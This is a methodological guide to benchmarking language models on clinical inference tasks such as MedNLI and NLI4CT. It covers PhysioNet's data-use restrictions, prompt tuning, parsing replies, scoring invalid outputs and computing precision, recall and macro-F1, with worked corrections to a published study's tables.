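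A translation can invalidate a label by misinterpreting an abbreviation. "No CP or fevers" entails that the patient has no angina because "CP" means chest pain, but "CP" can also stand for cerebral palsy. If the translator chose that meaning, the correct label would become neutral, while the answer key would still have entailment. A model that read the translated sentence correctly would then lose marks.

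Oğul et al. report best accuracies of 81.7% for Vietnamese, 77.6% for Russian and 76.3% for Turkish, compared with 90.0% for the best fine-tuned model in English. Both the models and the languages differ, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap is due to translation. Even a perfect translation would keep the drugs, units and writing habits of the original American intensive care notes, so a hospital in Ankara would still need to test the model on its own records.

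### Making the choice

It helps to decide first what the system should do when the source doesn't settle a claim. A system that checks hospital summaries should usually tell the doctor that the record doesn't address the claim, which requires three labels. MedNLI is the natural starting point, with MEDIQA 2019 as a second test and RadNLI for radiology reports. None of these sets tests whether the system can find the relevant sentence in a long record.

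For trial matching, NLI4PR is the closest fit, and comparing results on its two versions of each profile shows whether a model can handle a patient's own words. The eligibility statements in NLI4CT test whether a model understands criteria, but not whether it can apply them to a patient. GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 of 0.800 on NLI4CT fell to 0.692 when Jullien and colleagues tested it with the same kind of prompt on 400 patient-trial pairs from TREC 2022, the source of NLI4PR's profiles. NLI4PR has only one label for each patient-trial pair, so a model that excludes a patient for the wrong reason is still marked correct. A tool that reports on each criterion needs a test set with labels for each criterion.

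NLI4CT suits claims about the contents of a single trial report or a comparison of two, and BioNLI suits conclusions about biological mechanisms. NLI4CT's labels don't distinguish reports that refute a claim from reports that merely fail to mention it. If users need that distinction, a team could have two clinicians divide the 250 contradictions in NLI4CT's test set into those two groups.

None of the public test sets covered here fits a system that reads whole charts, reconciles conflicting notes or works mainly with outpatients. NLI4CT results also may not carry over to trials outside breast cancer. In these cases, a team can use a public test to discard weak models before it writes and labels pairs from its own documents, but the test can't show that any remaining model is good enough to use.

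## Run the language model and turn its replies into labels

Downloading MedNLI requires PhysioNet's permission, and the terms restrict which language models may receive the text. NLI4CT is easier to use because its premises come from a public trial registry.

### What PhysioNet allows

According to Shivade's dataset page, a researcher has to become a credentialed user, complete a course on research with human data, and sign a data use agreement to access the data. In June 2026, PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026) warned applicants of significant delays after staffing changes and reminded them to upload the course report, not the certificate.

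PhysioNet's *Credentialed Health Data Use Agreement 1.5.0* requires users not to share access with anyone, to use the data only for scientific research, and to release their code if they publish results. A company that wants to test a product should therefore first ask PhysioNet whether the test counts as research.

PhysioNet's current rule on language models, *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), covers MIMIC-III and its derivatives, including MedNLI. It states that the agreement prohibits sending the data to third parties through an API (the connection a program uses to reach a company's model) or an online platform. But it also requires researchers who do use a cloud service to verify that the service retains nothing, doesn't train on the data and lets no employee review it. If they can't verify this, they must not use the service.

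These two parts are hard to reconcile. The most plausible reading is that they forbid ordinary chatbot and API accounts but allow a service that meets every condition, at the researcher's own risk. PhysioNet strongly recommends running the model on local computers, which avoids the problem.

Older papers may rely on PhysioNet's more permissive 2023 notice, *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT*, which suggested four services from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. The 2025 notice endorses none and warns that a service with "zero data retention" may still log or cache text.

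PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) tell researchers to treat derived datasets and models as sensitive and to share them only on PhysioNet, under the original agreement. These include a classifier fine-tuned on MedNLI and presumably the logs of a test, since every prompt contains a sentence from a patient's note.

### Fix the prompt on the development set

A tester who tries several prompts on the test set and reports the best score will overstate the model's accuracy, because part of the best prompt's lead is luck. Suppose five prompts all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the test has 500 items. Each measured score will typically be off by about 1.8 points, and the best of five independent scores will average about 82%. Real prompts share many errors, so the inflation is usually smaller.

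NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine governments and the European Union, describes this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in such work. It recommends trying ideas on two to five items, tuning the prompt on a larger set, and leaving the final set untouched until the prompt is fixed. MedNLI's 1,395 development pairs suit the tuning well. NLI4CT has only 200, so a measured accuracy of 75% is uncertain by about six points either way.

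For MedNLI, the prompt should define the three labels the same way as the instructions given to the doctors. It should also specify how the reply must end, for example with "output:" and one label.

A prompt that improves one model's results can worsen another's. Kebdi and colleagues asked two models whether patients were eligible for trials, then added an instruction to reason step by step. Macro-F1 rose from 66.5% to 71.3% for Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 76.1% to 66.0% for Phi-4. The added instruction reversed the models' ranking, so a comparison based on either prompt alone would be misleading. It is fairer to tune a prompt for each model, with the same effort and on the same development pairs. NAAIMES allows prompts to differ in this way when the aim is to measure what each model can do, but the scoring must always be the same.

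### How much the prompt matters

The most systematic evidence on clinical NLI comes from Jullien, Freitas and colleagues in *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Natural Language Inference for Large Language Models* (2026; preprint July 2025). They tested five prompt styles on the 500 test items of NLI4CT, using GPT-4o-mini and four small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Phi families. They ran each small model both as released and after fine-tuning.

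The fine-tuning method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to them. Where the original model uses a matrix of weights W, the adapted model uses

W + (α/r)BA

where B and A are two thin matrices that share a short dimension r. The researchers set r to 8 and α to 16. For a matrix of 3,000 by 3,000, this means training 48,000 numbers instead of 9 million.

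GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples by answering 1,900 NLI4CT items in each prompt style. The researchers discarded the replies with wrong labels and trained each small model on 500 of the rest. This filter does not check the reasoning. One sample of step-by-step reasoning in the preprint reaches the correct label but gives 40 ng/ml as the typical cut-off for vitamin D deficiency, instead of the usual 20.

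The table gives macro-F1 scores, and those in the third and fourth columns are averages over the four small models. The last column gives the lowest share of valid replies from any small model before fine-tuning.

| Prompt style | What the model has to write | Small models | Small models, fine-tuned | GPT-4o-mini | Lowest share valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The label only | 0.535 | 0.514 | 0.643 | 96.2% |
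| Chain of thought | Step-by-step reasoning, then the label | 0.591 | 0.677 | 0.800 | 95.4% |
| ReAct | Alternating thoughts, checks of the text and observations | 0.584 | 0.663 | 0.798 | 89.4% |
| Self-critique | A draft, criticism of it and a final answer | 0.542 | 0.642 | 0.780 | 70.6% |
| QuaSAR | A translation into semi-formal logic, then the label | 0.522 | 0.640 | 0.759 | 75.4% |

To measure the influence of prompt style, the researchers used partial eta squared:

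partial η² = SS_prompt / (SS_prompt + SS_residual)

SS_prompt is the variation in scores that prompt style explains, and SS_residual is the variation that prompt style, model and fine-tuning all leave unexplained. The ratio was 0.44 for prompt style, 0.51 for the choice of model and 0.36 for fine-tuning. These ratios add up to more than 1 because each has a different denominator.

The abstract's claim that prompt type "alone accounts for up to 44% of the variance" refers to the variance that remains after controlling for model and fine-tuning. Because every small model ran under every prompt, both with and without fine-tuning, the three figures also give approximate shares of the total variance: 23% for prompt style, 31% for the model, 16% for fine-tuning and 30% unexplained.

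The direct prompt's low scores account for more than half of the prompt effect. The difference between prompts is probably smaller for current models that reason before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. Prompt style also shifted the balance between precision and recall, so two prompts with similar F1 can produce different errors.

### Set the sampling and leave room for the answer

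A language model produces a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token i a score z_i, and the temperature T determines how those scores become probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and at zero the model always picks that token. Testers often choose zero so that a repeated test gives the same replies. NAAIMES notes that replies can vary even at zero, for example because of how a provider groups requests into batches, although Dwivedi and Soni (2026) assumed in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* that zero guarantees identical replies. Providers may also serve the same model with different numerical precision or context length, so the record should name both the provider and the model.

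The limit on reply length can do more damage than the temperature. In *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a study of how models make environmental decisions, a short limit left about 95% of the replies from two reasoning models without a usable answer, because the models ran out of tokens while still reasoning. When the models were allowed to finish and then asked for the answer separately, in a fixed format that allowed only the listed options, 96% to 100% of replies were usable.

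Changing the method may affect scores. On models that don't reason first, the two methods agreed to within about 0.1 on AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is a loose match, so a tester should use the same method for every model in a comparison.

### Write the parser before seeing the scores

A parser is a program that reads a reply and returns a label. A simple one searches for the first label word. This works for one-word replies but can fail when the reply includes reasoning before the answer. In a self-critique example from the preprint by Jullien and colleagues, the draft ends with "Output: Entailment" and the final response ends with "Output: Contradiction". A parser that took the first label would record the draft's answer instead of the final one.

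The invented replies below show how this parser compares with a stricter one that accepts only a single label after the last "output:".

| Reply | First label word | Label after the last "output:" |
|---|---|---|
| Output: Neutral. | neutral | neutral |
| This is not a contradiction, since he may have a cough. Output: neutral | contradiction | neutral |
| Entailment would require that the (reply cut off) | entailment | invalid |
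| The note supports the statement. | invalid | invalid |

In the third row, the simple parser produces a label even though the model never gave an answer. A lenient parser can therefore raise the share of valid replies by adding labels that are little better than guesses.

Parser faults can also look like real effects. Dwivedi and Soni used five models to sort 200 news articles into four topics, giving each model between zero and eight solved examples. Their first parser missed many of the correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B, and correcting it raised the model's F1 by up to 206%. Even with the corrected parser, F1 fell from 0.907 with no examples to 0.635 with two. The first scores therefore combined a real decline with a programming error, and nobody could have separated the two from the scores alone.

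A parser's failure rate depends on both the model and the test. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports failure rates for pattern-matching parsers on multiple-choice tests. For Llama 3 8B, the rate was 0.1% on a set of school science questions and 25.2% on graduate-level ones. For the smallest EuroLLM model, it was above 66% on every test. A tester should therefore run about 50 development pairs first and read every reply the parser rejects, along with some it accepts.

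### Decide how invalid replies count

Suppose a model gives valid replies to 700 of a test's 1,000 items, and 560 of those replies are correct. If the tester drops the invalid replies, accuracy is 560/700, or 80%. If the tester counts them as wrong, accuracy is 560/1,000, or 56%. A second model that gives 1,000 valid replies and gets 700 right scores 70% either way, so it ranks below the first model when invalid replies are dropped and above it when they count as wrong.

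Some programs assign a default label when the parser finds none. On MedNLI, defaulting to "neutral", which is tempting because it seems to express uncertainty, would raise the score from 56% to about 66%. A third of the pairs are neutral, so about 100 of the 300 invalid replies would be correct by luck.

Researchers disagree about how to score refusals and unreadable replies. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing exams, counts both as wrong so that a model cannot raise its accuracy by declining hard questions. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-sorting test, does the same but points out that the score then mixes skill at the task with skill at following instructions. In that audit, Mistral 7B gave 2,771 unreadable replies on 38,377 documents, and excluding them raised its accuracy by about three points.

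Whether to leave out invalid replies matters a great deal for the small models in Jullien and colleagues' study. The published accuracies leave them out. With the QuaSAR prompt, for example, the DeepSeek model gave 377 valid replies and had an accuracy of 0.493. That matches 186 correct out of 377, but no whole number of correct answers out of 500 rounds to 0.493.

With the self-critique prompt, the same model gave valid labels for only 353 of the 500 items, and about 187 of those were correct, an accuracy of 0.530. Over all 500 items, accuracy is 37.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning raised the published accuracy by 4.5 points, to 0.575. With invalid replies counted as wrong, the gain is almost 20 points, from 37.4% to 57.0%, mostly because the fine-tuned model learned to finish with a label.

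Jullien and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised the share of valid replies above 97%. This is true of 19 of the 20 fine-tuned runs on NLI4CT. The exception is the Qwen model with the direct prompt, at 94.4%.

Stronger models produce far fewer invalid replies, and GPT-4o-mini gave none in this study. Even a few can matter when scores are close. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on Australian clinical policy, counting unreadable replies as wrong lowered Claude Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 twice gave two answers in one reply, the second correcting the first. Accepting the correction and rejecting the reply are both reasonable, but the tester should choose before seeing which option gives the higher score.

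The tester should rerun items whose requests timed out or were rejected, because these failures come from the connection and the model never had a chance to answer. The main score should count completed but invalid replies as wrong, and the tester should also report the share of valid replies and the accuracy among them. Accuracy among valid replies is useful because a clinic can send an unreadable reply to a person but may never notice a wrong label. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, similarly counts completed but unreadable replies as wrong in its standard accuracy and tracks format failures separately.

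### Repeat the run

Accuracy can stay nearly the same across runs even when many individual answers change. In Kebdi and colleagues' three runs on NLI4CT, each with a different random seed, the fine-tuned Phi-4's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. But the three runs gave the same label for only 410 of the 500 items (82.0%), and accuracy stayed stable because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

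The seeds probably affected the fine-tuning as well as the replies, so the three runs probably used slightly different models. Without fine-tuning, and with two solved examples in the prompt, agreement was 89.6% for Phi-4 and 91.2% for Qwen. About one statement in ten still received different labels in different runs, which would matter to a doctor who checked the same summary twice.

Three runs are a reasonable minimum for MedNLI. The tester should report the mean accuracy, the spread and the share of pairs that received the same label in every run. Taking the majority label from three runs is also legitimate, but it measures a system that queries the model three times, so the tester should not compare the result with another model's single run.

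### What to report

Another researcher can repeat a test only if the report gives the details below. The entries on the right describe an imaginary MedNLI run.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Test data | MedNLI 1.0.0, all 1,422 test pairs |
| Model | Exact version, date, local or provider's name, numerical precision |
| Prompt | Full text, pair IDs of any solved examples, and the number of prompts tried on the development set |
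| Settings | Temperature 0, limit of 4,000 tokens, reasoning effort "medium" |
| Parser | Published code; accepts one label after the last "output:" |
| Invalid replies | 11 in the first run (7 cut off, 4 without a label), counted as wrong |
| First run | 1,268 correct: 89.2% of all pairs, 89.9% of valid replies |
| Repeats | Three runs, with the mean, the spread and the share of pairs labelled the same each time |

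NAAIMES also recommends keeping complete logs of what the model received and wrote. For MedNLI, these logs contain text from patients' notes, so the tester has to store them securely and cannot post them publicly. For the same reason, the report should identify solved examples by pair ID. A file of pair IDs with the label from each run contains no note text and would let another credentialed researcher recalculate every score. Under PhysioNet's guidelines, the safest place to share this file is PhysioNet.

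## Compute precision, recall and F1 from the table of errors

A confusion matrix shows how many test pairs have each combination of correct label and model answer. It has a row for each correct label and a column for each answer, so correct answers lie on the diagonal and every other cell counts one kind of error. The matrix below, with totals added, comes from Herlihy and Rudinger, who ran a simple classifier on MedNLI's 1,422 test pairs. The classifier's scores are low because they gave it only the hypotheses.

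| Correct label | Answer: entailment | Answer: neutral | Answer: contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 255 | 151 | 68 | 474 |
| Neutral | 126 | 290 | 58 | 474 |
| Contradiction | 69 | 60 | 345 | 474 |
| Total | 450 | 501 | 471 | 1,422 |

The published matrix isn't marked to show which side holds the correct labels, but it must be the rows, because MedNLI has 474 test pairs for each label and only the rows each add up to 474. Conventions differ, and Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, puts the model's answers in the rows. Reading a matrix the wrong way round swaps each label's precision with its recall.

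### Scores for one label

Precision, recall and F1 each describe one label at a time, and all three come from the same three counts. For contradiction, the true positives (TP) are the 345 contradictions that the classifier labelled correctly. The false positives (FP) are the other pairs it called contradictions, which fill the rest of the column: 68 + 58 = 126. The false negatives (FN) are the contradictions it missed, which fill the rest of the row: 69 + 60 = 129. The formulas are:

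Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The classifier labelled 471 pairs "contradiction", and 345 of those labels were correct, a precision of 73.2%. It found 345 of the 474 actual contradictions, a recall of 72.8%. Its F1 is 690/945, or 73.0%. The same steps give the scores for the other two labels.

| Label | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
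| Entailment | 255 | 195 | 219 | 56.7% | 53.8% | 55.2% |
| Neutral | 290 | 211 | 184 | 57.9% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Contradiction | 345 | 126 | 129 | 73.2% | 72.8% | 73.0% |

If a model never predicts a label, its precision for that label is zero divided by zero, which is usually counted as zero. F1 is zero anyway, because there are no true positives and every pair with the label is a false negative.

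### Why F1 uses a harmonic mean

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The harmonic mean of two numbers is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. The reciprocals of precision and recall are (TP + FP)/TP and (TP + FN)/TP, and their average is (2TP + FP + FN)/(2TP). Inverting this gives the earlier formula for F1, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them. Suppose a model answers "contradiction" once in the test and is right. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 1/474, or 0.2%. It missed 473 contradictions, and its F1 is 0.4%, whereas an ordinary average of precision and recall would be 50.1%.

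F1 also equals the number of correct answers for a label divided by the average of how often the model gave the label and how many pairs have it. For entailment, that is 255 divided by the average of 450 and 474. For a given number of correct answers, F1 depends only on the sum of false positives and false negatives, so it treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. A clinic may consider one worse than the other, and a variant called Fβ can give that one more weight. F1 also leaves out true negatives (pairs that the model was right not to give the label), which the Matthews correlation includes.

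### Micro-F1 is accuracy under another name

There are two common ways to combine the labels' scores into one number. Micro-averaging adds up the counts for all the labels and then applies the formulas. In the worked matrix, the true positives add up to 890, the false positives to 532 and the false negatives to 532.

The last two totals have to be equal. When the classifier calls an entailment pair neutral, the error is a false positive for neutral and a false negative for entailment, so every wrong answer appears once in each total. With C correct answers and W wrong ones,

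micro-F1 = 2C / (2C + W + W) = C / (C + W) = accuracy

Micro-precision and micro-recall are also C / (C + W). For this classifier, all of them equal 890/1,422, or 62.6%. Herlihy and Rudinger reported this figure as micro-F1. Most MedNLI papers report accuracy, which can be compared directly with micro-F1.

The proof requires every pair to have exactly one correct label and exactly one answer, and an invalid reply breaks the second condition. An invalid reply counts as a false negative for the correct label but not as a false positive for any other label. The hypothetical MedNLI run in the previous section had 1,268 correct answers and 11 invalid replies. Its micro-precision is 1,268/1,411 (89.9%) and its micro-F1 is 89.5%. Its micro-recall is 1,268/1,422 (89.2%), the only one of the three that equals accuracy over all pairs.

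The simplest solution is to give invalid replies their own column in the matrix and report accuracy over all pairs. The tester should average F1 over only the three real labels. A program that treats "invalid" as a fourth label will give it an F1 of zero, lowering this run's macro-F1 from about 89% to about 67%.

### On a balanced test, macro-recall is accuracy too

Macro-averaging calculates a score for each label and then takes the plain average, so rare labels count as much as common ones. On MedNLI no label is rare. Suppose a test has N pairs and k equally common labels, and the model gets c_i pairs right for label i. Each label then has N/k pairs, so

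macro-recall = (1/k) × Σ c_i / (N/k) = Σ c_i / N = accuracy

In the worked matrix, the recalls for the three labels are 255/474, 290/474 and 345/474. Their average is 890/1,422, which equals the accuracy because each label has the same number of examples. Average recall also equals accuracy on NLI4CT, which has 250 test statements for each of its two labels, but not on a set such as RadNLI, where the number of examples differs between labels.

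When some labels are more common than others, macro-recall and accuracy can rank models differently. Opitz re-examined a 2017 competition in which systems labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The organisers ranked the systems by macro-recall. One of the two joint winners had a macro-recall of 68.1% and an accuracy of 65.8%. The fifth-placed system had a lower macro-recall (66.9%) but a higher accuracy (66.4%).

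On a balanced test, macro-precision and macro-F1 equal accuracy if the model gives each label exactly as often as it occurs, because each label's precision and recall then have the same denominator. Otherwise they can differ from accuracy. The classifier in the worked matrix came close to this condition, with 450, 501 and 471 answers against 474 pairs per label, and its averages are almost identical.

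| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.59% |
| Micro-precision, micro-recall and micro-F1 | 62.59% |
| Macro-recall | 62.59% |
| Macro-precision | 62.60% |
| Macro-F1 | 62.57% |

A MedNLI paper that reports accuracy along with averaged precision, recall and F1 therefore usually repeats the same result. Readers can't tell from these averages that the classifier's F1 was almost 18 points higher on contradictions than on entailments.

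A large gap between accuracy and macro-F1, however, means the model overuses some labels and neglects others. In their 2025 study of prompts, Jullien and colleagues also tested their models on 400 MedNLI pairs. After fine-tuning on NLI4CT, Llama 3.2 3B with the QuaSAR prompt had an accuracy of 0.522 but a macro-F1 of 0.424. If a model with that accuracy never answered "neutral" and gave the other two labels equally often, its macro-F1 would be 0.418. The fine-tuned model probably behaved close to this way, since NLI4CT has no neutral label.

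### Two formulas called macro-F1

Even a paper that says "macro-F1" may mean either of two things. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, call them "averaged F1" and "F1 of averages". Averaged F1 is the version used so far, the plain mean of the labels' F1 scores:

averaged F1 = (1/k) × Σ 2P_iR_i / (P_i + R_i)

F1 of averages takes the mean precision P̄ and the mean recall R̄ over all labels, and then combines them:

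F1 of averages = 2P̄R̄ / (P̄ + R̄)

Opitz and Burst proved that F1 of averages, which is calculated from mean precision and mean recall, is never lower than the mean of the per-label F1 scores. The gap can approach 0.5 with two labels and 0.44 with three. It is largest when some labels have high precision and low recall while others have the reverse, because averaging precision and recall first lets high values on some labels offset low values on others.

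One of their examples has 100 items with label A and 10,100 with label B. The classifier answers A for all the A items and for 10,000 of the B items. Label A has 100% recall and 1% precision, and label B has the reverse. Each label's F1 is about 2%, so averaged F1 is 2%, which is also the classifier's accuracy. But mean precision and mean recall are both 50.5%, so F1 of averages is too.

On balanced tests the difference is usually small. Opitz and Burst found differences of at most 0.8 points in simulations with four equally common labels, and in the worked MedNLI matrix the difference is 0.03 points. It can still be large for a model that rarely predicts one of the labels. The table compares two of the fine-tuned models that Jullien and colleagues ran on MedNLI with the QuaSAR prompt. The last column is calculated from their published macro-precision and macro-recall.

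| Model | Accuracy | Averaged F1 (published) | F1 of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.522 | 0.424 | 0.504 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.471 | 0.447 | 0.466 |

DeepSeek is ahead on averaged F1, but Llama is ahead on F1 of averages. Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1 because people choose macro-F1 to give each label equal weight, and F1 of averages can be high even for a model that is heavily biased towards some labels. Their advice seems right for MedNLI, since a model that hardly ever answers "neutral" should score lower for it.

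Readers often can't tell which formula a paper used. Opitz checked 42 overview papers from SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions that has included NLI4CT. Only 23.8% of them gave a formula for their metric. One team in a 2023 competition reported that it had trained and validated its system without knowing that the organisers calculated macro-F1 from averaged precision and recall.

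### When "macro-F1" covers only one label

NLI4CT's early papers use "macro-F1" to mean the F1 for entailment alone. The original NLI4CT paper also gives precision and recall, so a reader can rebuild the confusion matrix and calculate the real macro-F1.

One baseline Jullien and colleagues tested there was BM25, a formula that scores how many words two texts share. Its recall was 0.872, so it accepted 218 of the 250 true statements. Its precision was 0.490, so those 218 were 49% of the statements it accepted. That means it accepted about 445 statements, of which about 227 were false. The same steps work for RoBERTa-base, a small language model fine-tuned on the task.

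| | BM25 | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| True statements accepted (of 250) | 218 | 151 |
| False statements accepted (of 250) | 227 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 0.482 | 0.642 |
| F1 for entailment (the published F1) | 0.627 | 0.628 |
| F1 for contradiction | 0.151 | 0.655 |
| Macro-F1 (averaged) | 0.389 | 0.641 |

BM25 accepted nearly every statement, including more false ones than true ones, and did slightly worse than random guessing. Its actual macro-F1 is 25 points below RoBERTa's, although their published F1 scores are tied.

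Readers can't do this check with the overview of the 2024 competition, because Jullien and colleagues named macro-F1 as the metric without giving a formula, and their results table lists neither precision nor recall. A score of 0.80 from that table should not be compared with a macro-F1 of 0.80 from another paper until someone has recalculated the first score from the system's answers.

### Check a published table before using it

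The identities above also help find mistakes in published results. For example, the 2025 study of prompts by Jullien and colleagues uses different column definitions in its tables for three test sets.

For NLI4CT, the F1 column is a true macro-F1, but the precision and recall columns cover only entailment, according to the caption. GPT-4o-mini with the direct prompt has a precision of 0.630 and a recall of 0.696. Their harmonic mean is 0.661, while the F1 in the same row is 0.643. Both figures are correct, but a reader who expected the F1 to be calculated from the precision and recall beside it would suspect an error.

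The table for TREC, the patient-trial matching test, is more misleading because it appears to mix two kinds of recall in one column. The test has equal numbers of eligible and excluded patients, so macro-recall should be almost the same as accuracy. This holds for GPT-4o-mini with the chain-of-thought prompt, which has a recall of 0.700 and an accuracy of 0.699. But Llama 3.2 3B without fine-tuning has a recall of 0.843 and an accuracy of 0.573, so its recall must be for a single label. Someone comparing the two recalls would conclude that Llama was the better model, even though its accuracy was much lower.

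In the MedNLI table, recall is within 0.004 of accuracy for every small model, as it should be. But for GPT-4o-mini with the chain-of-thought prompt, accuracy is 0.797, precision is 0.797 and recall is 0.807. The precision and recall values in that row are probably swapped, which would make little difference here because they are so close.

Another inconsistency affects one of the study's conclusions. Jullien and colleagues cited GPT-4o-mini's results on NLI4CT to argue that prompts can raise recall while lowering precision. With the self-critique prompt, the model's recall for entailment was 0.890 and its precision 0.648. On 250 true and 250 false statements, it would therefore have accepted about 222 true statements and 121 false ones, and been right on about 351 of the 500, an accuracy of 70%. The published accuracy is 78.4%, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong. If the recall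 and the accuracy are right, precision was about 0.73, and the prompt lowered precision much less than the paper reports.

The trade-off may still be real. After fine-tuning with the same prompt, Phi-4-mini's precision of 0.768 and recall of 0.584 imply an accuracy of 70.4%, which matches the published figure. But readers could have settled the question for GPT-4o-mini if the paper had included its confusion matrix. For MedNLI, the matrix has nine numbers, or twelve with a column for invalid replies. It contains no text from patients' notes, and anyone can use it to calculate every score in this section.

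## Look at errors label by label, where F1 hides them

Suppose a tool compares the claims in a hospital summary with the patient's record and flags every claim that the record contradicts. If its F1 for contradiction is 0.80, it makes one error on that label, either a false positive or a false negative, for every two contradictions it correctly flags. The errors could be all false positives, all false negatives, or a mixture. The table shows three tools with this F1, each tested on claims that include 100 real contradictions.

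| | Precision | Recall | Contradictions found | Contradictions missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 0.67 | 1.00 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0.80 |
| Tool B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Tool C | 1.00 | 0.67 | 67 | 33 | 0 | 0.80 |

Tool A would flag every contradiction for a doctor, but one flag in three would be false. Tool C's flags would all be right, but it would leave a third of the contradictions in the summary unflagged.

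Which tool is better depends on what happens to flagged claims. If a doctor checks each one against the record, tool A's false alarms take some of the doctor's time, but tool C's misses may harm a patient. If the software deletes flagged claims automatically, tool A would remove 50 claims that the record doesn't contradict, so tool C would be safer. F1 can't show which tool suits a given use, because it weights both kinds of error equally.

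### Repairing a published example

GPT-4o-mini's results on NLI4CT provide a real case, but the published figures need correcting first. Jullien and colleagues compared prompts and concluded that the self-critique prompt gave the model its highest recall for entailment, and that the QuaSAR prompt, which asks for a translation into semi-formal logic, gave it its highest precision. As shown earlier, the precision and recall published for self-critique don't match the published accuracy, and the same is true for QuaSAR. QuaSAR's recall of 0.727 and precision of 0.832 would mean that the model accepted 182 of the 250 true statements and 37 of the 250 false ones, an accuracy of 79.0% rather than the published 76.0%.

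Exchanging precision and recall makes both rows fit:

| Step | Self-critique | QuaSAR |
|---|---|---|
| True statements accepted (recall × 250) | 0.648 × 250 = 162 | 0.832 × 250 = 208 |
| All statements accepted (divide by precision) | 162 / 0.890 = 182 | 208 / 0.727 = 286 |
| False statements accepted | 182 − 162 = 20 | 286 − 208 = 78 |
| False statements rejected | 250 − 20 = 230 | 250 − 78 = 172 |
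| Accuracy | (162 + 230) / 500 = 0.784 | (208 + 172) / 500 = 0.760 |

These counts also reproduce the published macro-F1 scores, 0.780 and 0.759.

The possible values of recall give independent evidence that the precision and recall columns were exchanged. A recall measured on 250 statements must be a whole number divided by 250. The printed recalls of 0.890 and 0.727 would require 222.5 and 181.75 correct statements, while the printed precisions of 0.648 and 0.832 correspond to exactly 162 and 208. GPT-4o-mini's rows for the chain-of-thought and ReAct prompts have the same problem, and exchanging the columns fixes it. Its row for the direct prompt is correct as printed.

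Precision and recall are probably swapped in more of the study's MedNLI table than just the chain-of-thought row. In all four of GPT-4o-mini's rows with reasoning prompts, accuracy matches the printed precision, and in three of them it differs from the printed recall.

The four small models that Jullien and colleagues fine-tuned on GPT-4o-mini's replies also support the corrected reading. After training on self-critique replies, they averaged 0.72 precision and 0.49 recall. After training on QuaSAR replies, they averaged 0.65 precision and 0.63 recall. The training set contained only replies with correct labels. If GPT-4o-mini behaved on the training items as it did on the test, about 59% of its correct self-critique replies would have been labelled contradiction, which would have trained the small models to favour that label.

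All these figures come from the preprint, so anyone quoting the precision and recall should first check the table in the version Jullien and colleagues published in 2026.

### Similar scores, four times as many false claims accepted

With the columns exchanged, the two prompts compare as follows.

| | Self-critique | QuaSAR |
|---|---|---|
| True statements rejected (of 250) | 88 (35%) | 42 (17%) |
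| False statements accepted (of 250) | 20 (8%) | 78 (31%) |
| F1 for entailment | 0.750 | 0.776 |
| F1 for contradiction | 0.810 | 0.741 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.780 | 0.759 |

The prompts are only two points apart on macro-F1, but someone using the model to check claims about clinical trials would accept nearly four times as many false claims with the QuaSAR prompt as with the self-critique prompt. However, the self-critique prompt rejects twice as many true statements.

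The study's conclusion about the two prompts is therefore probably backwards. Self-critique gave GPT-4o-mini its highest precision, and QuaSAR its highest recall. This is also easier to explain, because the self-critique prompt has the model look for gaps and logical flaws in its draft, so one would expect it to accept fewer statements, including fewer true ones.

F1 for entailment alone reverses the ranking and puts QuaSAR ahead. The 2023 NLI4CT competition used this score, so it would have ranked the prompt that accepts 31% of false statements above the one that accepts 8%.

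### Models that flag nearly everything

A high F1 for one label may only mean that the model gives that label very often. Zhang and Beheshti (2026) demonstrated this in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* on a related task, deciding whether a clinical note contains a medical error. The notes come in pairs that differ by a single sentence, and only one note in each pair contains an error. The model sees one note at a time, and the researchers then count the pairs in which it flagged the faulty note and cleared the correct one. Tossing a coin for each note would achieve this in 25% of pairs.

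One study tested 15 open models on four sets of notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. On the largest English set, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B had the highest F1 scores, all above 0.65. But these models flagged about 95% of all notes and got both notes right in only 4.5% to 5.9% of pairs, the three worst results of the 15.

GPT-5 mini, a stronger OpenAI model tested on the same set, got both notes right in 42.3% of pairs, but its F1 was only 0.66. A program that flagged every note would have had an F1 of 0.685, because 311 of the 597 notes contain an error.

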